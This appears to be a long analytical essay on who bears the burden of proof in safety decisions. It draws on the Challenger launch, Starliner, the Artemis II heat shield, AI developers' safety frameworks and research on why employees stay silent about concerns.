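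The burden of proof shifted between Lund's presentation and Kilminster's return to the line. Lund had treated the lack of data below 53°F as a reason to wait, but Marshall's managers did not accept this. In testimony published by the Rogers Commission, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, said that NASA asked for more data to show that temperature in itself made the problem more serious. When Kilminster came back, he said that the effects of temperature were a concern but that the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching. Lund's engineers had also thought the data inconclusive, but between nine and eleven o'clock that uncertainty had gone from a reason against launching to a reason for it.

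Mulloy denied that NASA had directed Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before many other flights. Lund and Boisjoly testified after seven people had died, and both had reason to stress the pressure on them. Kilminster's statement is better evidence because he made it before anyone knew the outcome. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "at the urging of Marshall" to accommodate a major customer.

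The Commission's finding on the burden of proof concerns a different dispute, on the morning of the launch. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that ice on the launch pad would do no damage. NASA launched anyway, and the Commission said NASA appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was not safe. The ice did not cause the accident. The Commission also criticised Rockwell for giving ambiguous advice.

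A clear standing rule might have kept the burden of proof on NASA. During the caucus, McDonald told Mulloy that the motor was supposedly qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought that was absurd, because such a large mass of propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. But no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, so the objectors had to argue for a new rule overnight.

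### Why the burden decides the outcome when data are few

Suppose NASA would accept at most a 1% chance of losing a shuttle. It could require evidence that the risk was below 1% before launching, or evidence that the risk was above 1% before stopping a launch. With data from thousands of comparable flights, both rules would nearly always lead to the same decision.

All 24 of NASA's earlier shuttle flights had come back. If the true risk had been almost 12% per flight, there would still have been about a 5% chance of this happening (0.883^24 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a 1% risk to the same standard takes about 300 successful flights. The record was therefore compatible with a risk well above or well below 1%, and the decision depended on who had to supply the missing evidence. There was even less evidence for a launch at 26°F, since no shuttle had flown with its O-rings below 53°F.

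It was also impossible for anyone to prove that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that if he had proved that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because only one of the six joints in Challenger's boosters leaked.

Placing the burden of proof on the people who want to launch can also set an impossible standard. If NASA had insisted on 300 successful flights before it trusted the shuttle, the shuttle would never have flown. An organisation that asks for proof of safety has to accept other kinds of evidence, such as tests and calculated margins, and should say in advance how much is enough. Otherwise an objector can demand certainty just as unreasonably as a manager can. Mulloy had a point that 53°F was only the lowest temperature anyone had tried, and that nobody had derived it as a physical limit. But finding a better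 limit required testing joints at lower temperatures, which meant delaying the launch.

### What the flight record showed

The people on the call used only part of the flight record. According to the Rogers Commission, the managers looked at temperature only for the flights with ring damage. There were seven of these, with joints at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest flights each had two damaged joints and the rest had one, so from these seven flights alone, cold seems to make no difference to damage.

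The flights without damage change the picture:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The Commission went further and said that damage was almost certain below 65°F. Four flights are too few to show that, because even if the real rate were one in two, all four would be damaged one time in sixteen. All seven damaged flights had also landed safely, so damage did not necessarily lead to disaster.

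Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted a statistical model to 23 of the earlier launches. They found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. At 31°F, which they took as the launch temperature, they put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at at least 13%. Waiting until it was 60°F would have cut this to about 2%.

The estimate depends on extending a curve more than 20 degrees below the coldest previous flight, and Dalal and colleagues built the model knowing which part had failed. The estimate also implies that Challenger would probably have survived, so a manager who expected a safe flight was not foolish. But under the stopping rule set out earlier, a delay that removes 11 percentage points of risk is justified if losing the shuttle and its crew is more than about nine times as bad as waiting.

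### Whether the engineers argued badly

Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, blames the engineers' analysis. In his 1997 essay *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, he calls the failure to assess the link between cool weather and earlier damage the "clear proximate cause" of the accident. None of the 13 charts the engineers sent compared damage with temperature for every flight. Tufte thinks a single graph that did so would have stopped the launch.

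Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart of O-ring damage against temperature. The engineers had calculated ring temperatures for only two of the flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures the September before the Challenger launch and never received them. He and his co-authors also accused Tufte of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures, and of counting all kinds of damage when the engineers were worried about blow-by, the leaking of hot gas past the rings. The engineers had one very bad result at 53°F, a bench test that also suggested cold was dangerous, and no experience of colder launches. They did not claim to have established a trend.

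Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his account fits his statement on the call that he had no more data to offer. His complaint about mixed temperatures weakens Tufte's case less, since the calculated joint temperatures that the Rogers Commission lists for the damaged flights are also concentrated in the cold. The Commission also found that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link between cold and joint damage, but that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one. So Tufte is right that the two organisations missed something important, but it is unfair to put most of the blame on a few engineers who had an afternoon to prepare.

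His criticism also assumes that the engineers had to make the case against launching. A good graph might have persuaded Marshall despite that burden. But if the burden of proof had been on the people who wanted to launch, they would have had to draw the graph, and not having one would have been a reason to wait.

### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan first assumed the launch was a case of misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers", as she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. After a year with some 5,000 pages of hearing transcripts, she found that the apparent violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", according to an interview in Times Higher Education. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. She attributes it to what she calls the normalisation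 of deviance, in which people accept small departures from what they expected until the departures seem ordinary.

The O-ring design allowed for no erosion. On the second flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. Tests later showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so in 1984 managers accepted a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches, a margin of about 5%. Further tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. Then in April 1985 a primary ring in a different type of joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, so hot gas reached the secondary ring. Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold until somebody resolved the problem or justified flying with it, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Feynman compared the process to Russian roulette, because each safe return became a reason to lower the standard for the next flight.

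Mulloy had the authority to waive a launch constraint, which supports Vaughan's claim that nobody broke any rules. But the claim is hard to accept in full, because the Rogers Commission found that NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and that officials at that level apparently never learned of this one. Vaughan's main argument doesn't depend on that claim. The burden of proof had been shifting onto the objecting engineers for years before the teleconference. By January 1986, flying with damaged seals was established practice, and the engineers who wanted to stop looked like the people proposing a change.

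### The same choice in AI safety frameworks

AI developers make a similar choice about who bears the burden of proof when they write their safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangerous abilities they test for and what precautions follow. Testers can show that a frontier model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If they fail to show this, that is weaker evidence that the model can't, because they may have asked the wrong questions or used the model badly. When the results are unclear, either the company has to show that the model lacks the ability, or the evaluators have to show that it has it.

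Anthropic faced unclear results when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company said it had not determined that the model had crossed the capability threshold for stricter safeguards, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, including filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and better protection against theft of the model. Kilminster drew the opposite conclusion from inconclusive evidence, but Anthropic had an easier choice because it could add safeguards and still release the model.

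OpenAI worded its rule differently. Its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires special safeguards before release once a model reaches a "High" level of ability, and an internal advisory group weighs the evidence. Read literally, the rule applies only once somebody finds the ability. But in July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The result was much the same as at Anthropic, but managers under pressure can more easily drop a precaution they chose case by case than one their own rules require.

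A strict rule can come under pressure too. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, explaining that quick biology tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, but could not show that it was high. The new version requires regular public reports on the risks, but drops the earlier promise to halt on its own if safeguards fell short. The company must still argue its case, but it no longer automatically has to stop if it fails to make it.

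On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories across the industry agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and be required to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). The suggested measure is how well a model predicts text, which reflects general ability rather than any particular danger. A laboratory would therefore have to provide this evidence on reaching a limit, even if no evaluator had found anything wrong.

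That resembles Thiokol's 53°F line, and it is open to Mulloy's objection that the number marks the limit of experience, not the limit of safety. The limits are also meant to change over time, as Marshall's erosion limit did. They would protect people only if laboratories raised them because someone had shown that the safeguards worked, not because the laboratories had passed the previous limit without an accident.

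## Objections filtered out and objections answered: Starliner and Artemis II

The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers put their case directly to NASA's managers, but the officials who gave the final approval never heard it. Most objections in a large organisation also depend on intermediaries. An engineer tells a manager, the manager summarises the concern for another manager, and the decision-maker hears only the last summary.

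Two recent NASA decisions show how differently one agency can treat an objection. In 2024, NASA launched two astronauts in Boeing's Starliner capsule, although nobody had explained why its thrusters kept failing. In 2026, it sent four astronauts around the Moon with a heat shield of the same design as one that had lost large chunks on its previous flight. Both crews came home safely.

### How Starliner came to carry a crew

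NASA's Commercial Crew Program pays private companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX's Crew Dragon has done so since 2020. NASA wanted Starliner as a second, different vehicle, so that a fault in one would not leave the agency unable to reach orbit.

Starliner steers with small thrusters, some of which failed on both of its earlier, uncrewed test flights. Ten shut down in December 2019 after a clock error made them fire too much, and three more failed in May 2022. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), a letter to staff, NASA's administrator complained that the inquiries into those flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted the fault as an "unexplained anomaly". Tests before the 2019 flight had already pointed to a possible cause by showing that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. NASA accepted the risk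 and went ahead with a crewed flight. According to investigators quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), it did so without resolving the heat problem, "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks".

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on 5 June 2024 for a stay of one to two weeks. As they approached the station, five of Starliner's 28 thrusters failed, according to Payload's *NASA agency failed Starliner astronauts*. The capsule could no longer move forward, and the crew had only partial control over which way it pointed. Controllers got four of the thrusters working again, and Starliner docked. The helium that pressurises the propulsion system had also leaked before launch, and during the mission seven of the eight helium manifolds leaked, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule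 pressure* (2026).

NASA and Boeing argued for most of that summer over whether the two astronauts should come home in Starliner, and NASA decided against it. The empty capsule landed safely in September, but another thruster failed on the way down. Only one backup remained for that direction of control, and the investigators wrote that losing it would have killed anyone on board. Wilmore and Williams returned in a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after nine months in space.

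### What people told the investigators

NASA set up an independent investigation in February 2025. The team interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, and finished that November. NASA published the team's report of about 300 pages, with redactions, on 19 February 2026.

*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces the investigators' main passage on dissent. They wrote that crew programme and Boeing leaders seemed ready to undock with the crew aboard, which many colleagues saw as "premature and dismissive of unresolved technical concerns". Some managers presented data so optimistically that interviewees took it for "lobbying rather than objective analysis". One person recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Another compared opposing the leadership to "pushing a rock uphill".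 The investigators concluded that the leaders' apparent certainty had "created organizational silence, resistance to collaboration, and stagnation in decision making".

Others described open hostility. "There was yelling in meetings," one official told the team, and another called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Witnesses described people berating safety engineers on muted microphones, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Some interviewees felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Robert Lund had said much the same about the Challenger teleconference.

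This evidence mostly reflects the views of people who lost patience with the programme's leaders. They spoke after NASA had brought Starliner home without its crew, when everyone knew which side had prevailed. The leaders had complaints too, and felt overwhelmed by input from outside the programme. Some interviewees suggested a fairly innocent reason for the leaders' attitude. Several leaders had learned their jobs on the space shuttle, whose crews often had no refuge in orbit and no other way home, so accepting some risk was the only option.

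The objectors also got the result they wanted. They felt ignored, but NASA's wider governance required more analysis before a final decision, and discussions improved after Boeing replaced some key people. This took months, which NASA had only because the crew could wait on the station, and there was no similar second chance for a concern that got lost before the launch.

NASA accepted most of the blame. In his letter, Isaacman said the failures of decision-making and leadership were more troubling than those of the hardware, and promised that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had found and corrected the causes of its faults. He also classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", the agency's most serious category. That category covers any accident that costs more than $2 million, so it does not imply that the flight was as serious as the Challenger disaster. NASA had avoided the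 classification in 2024, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation, and had at first let the programme investigate itself. Boeing did not dispute the report. It said it was grateful for the investigation and had made "significant cultural changes" in the 18 months since the flight (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

Isaacman had reasons to be harsh. He was criticising his predecessors, and he had paid for and commanded two private missions with SpaceX, Boeing's rival. Roulette (2026) reported for Reuters that lawmakers had raised his ties to SpaceX's Elon Musk at his confirmation. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took office in December.

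### How a warning fades on its way up

A warning can disappear between an engineer and a decision-maker without anyone lying. The chain of messages below is invented, but the fault is based on Starliner's.

| Who | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The thrusters can get hotter than the limits we tested them to. Three failed on the last flight and we don't know why. We should not fly a crew until we have tested them at those temperatures. | |
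| Team leader | Thruster temperatures may exceed test limits, and the cause of the last failures is unconfirmed. We recommend more testing. | The request not to fly first |
| Propulsion manager | Thruster heating is under study. The capsule can fly with several thrusters out. | The unknown cause |
| Programme manager | Thruster heating: known risk, accepted for this flight. | The size of the hazard |
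| Final briefing | No open issues prevent launch. | Any sign that someone objected |

Each of these people could defend what they wrote. The team leader had to fit a dozen concerns on one page, and a recommendation for more tests seemed to cover this one, but it turned the engineer's condition for flying into a suggestion. The propulsion manager added a true and reassuring fact about spare thrusters. Spares are much less reassuring if the same heat can disable several thrusters at once, but readers would see that problem only if they knew the cause was unconfirmed. The programme manager put the concern into a standard category and called it "accepted", which was accurate because the programme had accepted it. Whoever prepared the final briefing listed only the issues that still needed a decision.

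The decision-maker now cannot tell whether colleagues investigated and resolved the concern or just shortened it. Asking "are there any open issues?" will not help, because colleagues would honestly answer no.

The Starliner investigators reported several things that would push a real chain in this direction. Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance* reports that interviewees suspected people were selecting or sanitising information before sharing it. Some had seen colleagues dismiss questions as "too detailed" or "out of scope", with no process to make sure anyone dealt with them later. Managers also had a reason to soften bad news about Boeing. According to Roulette, NASA officials worried that the company might leave the programme, and the investigators linked risk acceptance to a "reluctance to challenge Boeing's interpretations". In the five years before the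 crewed flight, the programme also spent 41 months within six months of a scheduled launch date, which probably added to the pressure.

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly small losses add up. Suppose four people in turn have to pass a warning on, and each does so at full strength with probability 0.8. If they act independently, the chance that it arrives intact is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

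So the warning will probably arrive weakened or not at all, even though each person is fairly reliable. For it to arrive at full strength 80% of the time, each of the four would have to pass it on at full strength about 95% of the time.

The 0.8 is made up, and the calculation leaves out a lot. It counts a warning as either intact or not, but a weakened warning may still prompt a good decision-maker to ask questions. It also omits concerns that engineers never raise. If people who think "why bother?" raise only half of their concerns, the 41% falls to about 20%.

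The four managers are also unlikely to act independently. If they all defer to the same director, they may all pass a warning on or all drop it, and the chance of it arriving could be as high as 80%. But the 20% that are dropped would then be the warnings the director least wants to hear, and those may well be the most important.

Filtering isn't always a fault. NASA's leaders couldn't read every concern from every engineer, so managers have to drop some. They need to drop the trivial ones and keep the serious ones, and a single average like 0.8 doesn't show whether they do.

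One possible remedy is to give objections a second route to the decision-maker. Suppose the engineer can also take the concern to someone who reports directly to the decision-maker, and that person also passes it on with probability 0.8. If the two routes are independent, both fail 0.59 × 0.2 ≈ 12% of the time, so the warning arrives intact 88% of the time. NASA's formal dissent process offers a route of this kind. A simpler measure is to attach the engineer's original wording to every summary, so that anyone further up can see what the summary left out.

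### The heat shield that came back damaged

NASA built its Orion capsule to take astronauts to the Moon and back. The heat shield on its base is 16.5 feet across and made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it absorbs heat. When Orion returned from its uncrewed Artemis I flight in late 2022, engineers found more than 100 places, some more than an inch deep, where charred material had broken off in pieces.

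NASA was slow to show the public how bad the damage looked. In March 2023 Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager, said that some char had "ablated away differently" than the models had predicted. Photographs came out only in May 2024, in a report by NASA's inspector general.

Engineers meanwhile looked for the cause. Orion returns from the Moon by a "skip entry", in which it dips into the atmosphere, rises again to lose speed and heat, and then makes its final descent. NASA concluded that gas had formed inside the hot Avcoat during the skip and could not escape, so the pressure cracked the outer layer. According to Amit Kshatriya, then a senior official in the Moon programme, the main clue was that the few more permeable parts of the shield had not cracked (*Artemis reentry*, The Space Review, 2024). NASA also reproduced the cracking on the ground. An independent review team agreed about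 the cause, but NASA redacted almost all of the team's final report.

The shield already fitted for Artemis II was even less permeable than the first one. Replacing it would have delayed the mission by a year or more. In December 2024, NASA decided to keep the shield and change how Orion re-entered the atmosphere. Orion would come in more steeply, with a much shorter skip, so that it spent less time in the conditions that had trapped the gas. This meant it could fly only 1,775 nautical miles after entering the atmosphere, down from 4,800, which gave controllers less room to avoid bad weather. The change also shortened each launch window by about half.

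### The meeting in January 2026

The best-known critic of this plan was Charles Camarda, a heat-shield specialist and former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. He compared the plan to "playing Russian roulette" (Gioino, 2026, *'It's 13 minutes of things that have to go right'*). On 8 January 2026 Isaacman brought him and Danny Olivas, another former astronaut and critic, to NASA headquarters to go through the evidence. Two reporters also attended.

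Olivas concluded that NASA understood the problem well enough to fly, but Camarda was not convinced. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda (2026) wrote that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final, and that nobody let Camarda present his own case. He had been able to read some of the restricted documents, but only for one day.

Camarda's main technical complaint was about the Crack Indicator Tool, a computer model that NASA used to judge where cracks might start. Engineers had calibrated it on flat samples four to six inches wide, and it did not model how a crack then grows and breaks a chunk loose, as happened on Artemis I. NASA had also used Monte Carlo simulation, running a model many times with varied inputs to see how often something goes wrong. Camarda argued that no number of runs can reveal a failure that the model leaves out.

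He also disputed NASA's account of the cause. He wrote that a chart in another technical report showed that 40 to 45% of the medium and large chunks had broken off during the first burst of heating, before the skip could have caused damage. He therefore expected that changing the path "would do little to prevent spallation", the engineers' term for material breaking off in chunks. In the review team's report, he had also found a picture of a sample that cracked and shed material in a ground test in 2019, three years before Artemis I. When he asked the team to show the picture to Isaacman, Kshatriya replied, "Hindsight is 20/20."

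Camarda says the programme's leaders had dismissed an earlier objection. The Apollo capsules held their Avcoat in a honeycomb, whose walls kept cracks from spreading. When NASA switched to solid blocks after a test flight in 2014, engineers at its Johnson Space Center filed a dissenting opinion.

Camarda's note gives only his side, and he wrote it in anger. He had also published a book about NASA's failings the year before. But most of what he wrote about the model and the charts is specific enough for another engineer to check, and it concerns the heat shield, not only the people in charge of it.

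Camarda wanted a model that could predict spallation before anyone flew, which is a very demanding standard. He conceded that even the retired NASA researcher he had brought to the meeting, who had built a far more complete model, could not predict it. NASA was relying on weaker evidence from ground tests that imitated the new path, in which the damage stayed small. As a fallback, its engineers showed a test at the end of the meeting in which they had held a torch to the structure underneath the shield, to suggest that this offered some protection if a block failed. Camarda called that a "Hail Mary" pass, but it was reasonable to test, because the danger to the crew depends on both how likely a chunk is to come off and what happens afterwards.

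### What the safe landing proves

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down in the Pacific on 10 April, with its crew of four unharmed. Photographs of a white patch on the capsule soon led to claims online that the heat shield had failed, according to WRTV's *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online* (2026). But NASA (2026) reported that the first inspections found nothing unusual, and that the shield had lost far fewer and much smaller pieces of char than on Artemis I. By the time NASA's independent Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the findings in late summer, the count of places with char loss was about nine, compared with more than 100 on Artemis I. Paul Hill, a panel member, called the shield's condition "highly satisfying", according to an Ars Technica article reposted in *Raumfahrt* (2026).

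The landing and the inspection are separate pieces of evidence, and the landing is much the weaker. Taken literally, Russian roulette means a one-in-six chance of disaster, so even on Camarda's view the crew had an 83% chance of coming home. Suppose the alternative was a risk of 1%, which makes a safe landing 99% likely. Someone who thought the two estimates equally plausible before the flight should afterwards give Camarda's a probability of

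0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.99) ≈ 46%.

The crew's safe return should therefore have lowered that person's estimate only from 50% to 46%. If Camarda had put the risk at 5%, the estimate would have fallen by about one point.

Another critic, Ed Pope, had made the same point before the launch. He told Scientific American that the mission would probably end successfully, because he did not think the risk was over 50%. He objected because NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it again without a crew. Since he expected a safe landing, it is not evidence against his objection.

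The inspection is a better test because the two sides had made different predictions. Hu had said beforehand that Orion might lose some char, but "not to the magnitude we saw in Artemis I", according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. Camarda had said that the new path would make little difference. His own figures suggest that roughly 40 places would still have lost material if the new path had prevented only the damage that came after the first burst of heating. This estimate is rough because his percentages cover only the larger chunks and the new path changed the whole pattern of heating. Still, the number of places that lost material fell by more than 90%, on a shield that he considered more likely to shed material than the first. He seems to have been wrong about this, and NASA's explanation of the cause now looks considerably stronger.

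The April inspection does not affect his complaint that NASA had no proven way to predict spallation, because the complaint was about what NASA knew in January. NASA might have had a good explanation but a weak model, and a single flight can't show how the shield would behave across the full range of conditions it might meet. NASA does not intend to find out, and from Artemis III onwards it will use more permeable Avcoat, which should also let it go back to a longer and more flexible return path.

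Whether Camarda was reasonable depends on how the risk looked before the flight. If losing the crew would have been 20 times as bad as delaying to replace the shield, the stopping rule favoured waiting only if a new shield would remove more than five percentage points of risk. Someone who put the risk at one in six should have waited, while someone who put it at 1% should have flown. Both could follow the same rule and disagree only about the size of the hazard, which was an honest engineering dispute. The outcome also gives no reason to think Camarda didn't mean what he said, because a safe landing can't distinguish a sincere overestimate of the danger from a deliberate exaggeration. He had been asking NASA to bring in outside experts since June 2023.

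The same reasoning applies to the people who opposed bringing the Starliner crew home in their capsule. The capsule landed safely too, and nobody takes that as proof that they were timid. In their case the inspection supported them, because the capsule had lost a thruster its crew might have needed.

### Why one objection fared better than the other

NASA did far more about the heat-shield problem on Artemis I than about Starliner's thrusters. It found a cause it could reproduce and changed the Artemis II flight to deal with it, giving up range and launch days. With Starliner, it accepted a fault it could not explain, and engineers were still looking for the root cause in February 2026. The heat-shield team also made a public prediction that an inspection could prove wrong, whereas nobody could have held the Starliner programme to "known risk, accepted" in the same way.

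New leadership is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Members of the safety panel praised Isaacman, and its chair said that his openness about Starliner had turned the culture around. But NASA chose the new re-entry path in December 2024 under Bill Nelson, who had also been administrator while the Starliner teams were shouting at each other. Isaacman's own explanation, reported by Wattles for CNN in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*, was that NASA had procured the Moon rocket in a more traditional way, with closer oversight, and that he had sent "second and third and fourth sets of eyes" to look at the mission. He said this a few weeks before he hoped to launch it, so he had reason to be reassuring, but the point about contracts is plausible. On Starliner, NASA had left Boeing to lead the design, and the investigators found that NASA's engineers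 knew too little about the capsule to judge it properly.

The critics' complaints about procedure are also still valid despite the good result. The January meeting came 13 months after the decision and less than three months before the launch, when the capsule was already on top of its rocket. By then NASA could explain its decision to Camarda, but he had almost no chance of changing anything. Isaacman deserves credit for inviting him at all and for letting reporters watch. An earlier meeting, where Camarda could present his charts and the engineers had to respond to them, would have been a much better test of the plan.

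The redactions did more lasting damage. NASA restricted the documents partly under arms-export rules, and some of the restrictions may have been unavoidable, but an independent review reassures outsiders only if they can read it. Camarda wrote that the leader of the review team told its members early on that they would all have to agree with the report and that it would contain no dissenting opinions. If so, the report also filtered out objections, because a reader could not tell whether the members had agreed from the start or given way. He also wrote that one member said he would not fly on Artemis II and later changed his mind. Camarda attributed this to a flood of one-sided information, but it is just as possible that good evidence persuaded him. A published account of the member's doubts and the answers to them would have let others judge.

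Camarda also thought that NASA's employees and contractors were afraid to contradict the programme in public. He gave the example of Dan Rasky, who had spent many years at the agency and helped develop another heat-shield material. Rasky shared some of Camarda's concerns but would not discuss them on television until after he retired on 31 December 2025.

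## What speaking up costs employees: the measurements

Rasky's caution is weak evidence of how common such silence is or whether the fear behind it is justified. Researchers have tried to measure both with interviews, surveys, experiments and court records. Most of their numbers concern fraud or workplace problems in general, so they apply only roughly to safety objections.

### What employees keep to themselves

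Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. These concerns were most often about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, followed by problems with how the organisation worked. Only about half of the interviewees generally felt comfortable raising concerns.

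Thirty per cent of the employees feared being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, and 25% thought that speaking up would achieve nothing. Fewer (22.5%) feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. Milliken and colleagues suggest that coworkers stop trusting the supposed troublemaker and cooperate less, so the person's work suffers, which seems to confirm the label. This can happen without any manager making a decision that a court could examine.

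The interviewees were part-time business students at one university who had volunteered for a study of when people speak up to their bosses. People who had stayed silent about a concern may have been more likely to volunteer, so the figure for employees in general could be lower than 34 in 40. The figure also counts anyone who stayed silent even once, so it doesn't measure what share of all concerns go unspoken.

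Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the unspoken rules behind this silence. They began with interviews at a large corporation and then used surveys to test whether the same beliefs were common elsewhere. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), on the blog From the pages, lists the five beliefs they measured:

- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
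- Nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages a career.

These beliefs helped predict who stayed silent even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other explanations. The rule about solid data is especially harmful to safety objections, because employees who hold it demand proof of themselves before any manager asks for it. Rodney Rocha wanted pictures of Columbia's wing because he lacked data, and under this rule he would have kept quiet. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that, even without intense fear, speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". Staff may therefore stay silent even if their manager has never punished anyone.

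People are also reluctant to pass on bad news of any kind, which psychologists have called the "mum effect" since 1970. Milliken and colleagues, reviewing this research, attribute the reluctance to the discomfort of delivering the news. That discomfort is reasonable, since the messenger experiments found that people tend to dislike whoever brings bad news. Several studies also found that subordinates play down negative information when they report to superiors. They seem to do this most when they want promotion and don't trust the boss, though the evidence on that is inconsistent.

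Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan tested another explanation for employees' silence, a feeling of powerlessness, with a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports that they found powerlessness plays a key role. The experiment matters because a survey alone cannot show whether powerlessness causes silence or results from it.

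### How managers rate people who challenge them

Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compared employees who try to change accepted practice with those who defend it. People who raise safety objections nearly always belong to the first group. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises his three studies. The first used data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors and found that people who challenged accepted practice tended to get lower performance ratings. That could simply mean weaker performers complain more.

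The second study makes that explanation less likely. Burris asked 45 business students and working professionals to play a manager and read about an employee who spoke up in one way or the other. Participants rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates made supply decisions for an imaginary chain of bookshops. Challengers again tended to get worse ratings and less support for their ideas. So challenging may harm an employee's standing and also make them less likely to be believed.

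The stakes were as low as in the experiments on threatened managers. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (Burris, Detert and Romney, 2013) notes earlier findings that speaking up can also benefit employees, because the aim is usually to improve something. Research reported by Mendoza School of Business found that employees with strong relationships with their bosses were no more likely to raise objections, and that their bosses were no more receptive. The researchers had expected a good relationship to protect a challenger.

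### How often retaliation follows

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles per case. Employees exposed 27 of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their duties.

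That percentage is based on only 17 people, as Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*. It is also unclear which way the sample is biased. Employees who expected the worst presumably hid their names or said nothing, so the figure may be too low for employees in general. But these were serious cases at large companies, and a company may retaliate harder over a public scandal than over an awkward question in a meeting.

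Dey and colleagues used a much larger sample, drawn from more than 5,000 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012 under the False Claims Act. This American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers. According to the employees' court filings, the company fired them in more than a third of cases and harassed them in about 16%, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. Companies mostly ignored the original complaint and opened an internal investigation in just 6% of cases.

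The long-term damage looked milder. Dey and colleagues matched whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. One, five and ten years after filing, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in divorces or legal trouble. Among 89 whistleblowers with online career profiles, 52% moved to a job at least as good as the old one, and on average they found it within about a year.

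Dey and colleagues estimated income from the median for each person's neighbourhood, which would miss someone who took a large pay cut but didn't move. People whose careers collapsed may also be less likely to keep an online profile. And False Claims Act whistleblowers could expect a reward of about $140,000 on average, which more than covers two decades of the estimated loss. An engineer who objects to a faulty seal usually can't expect such a reward.

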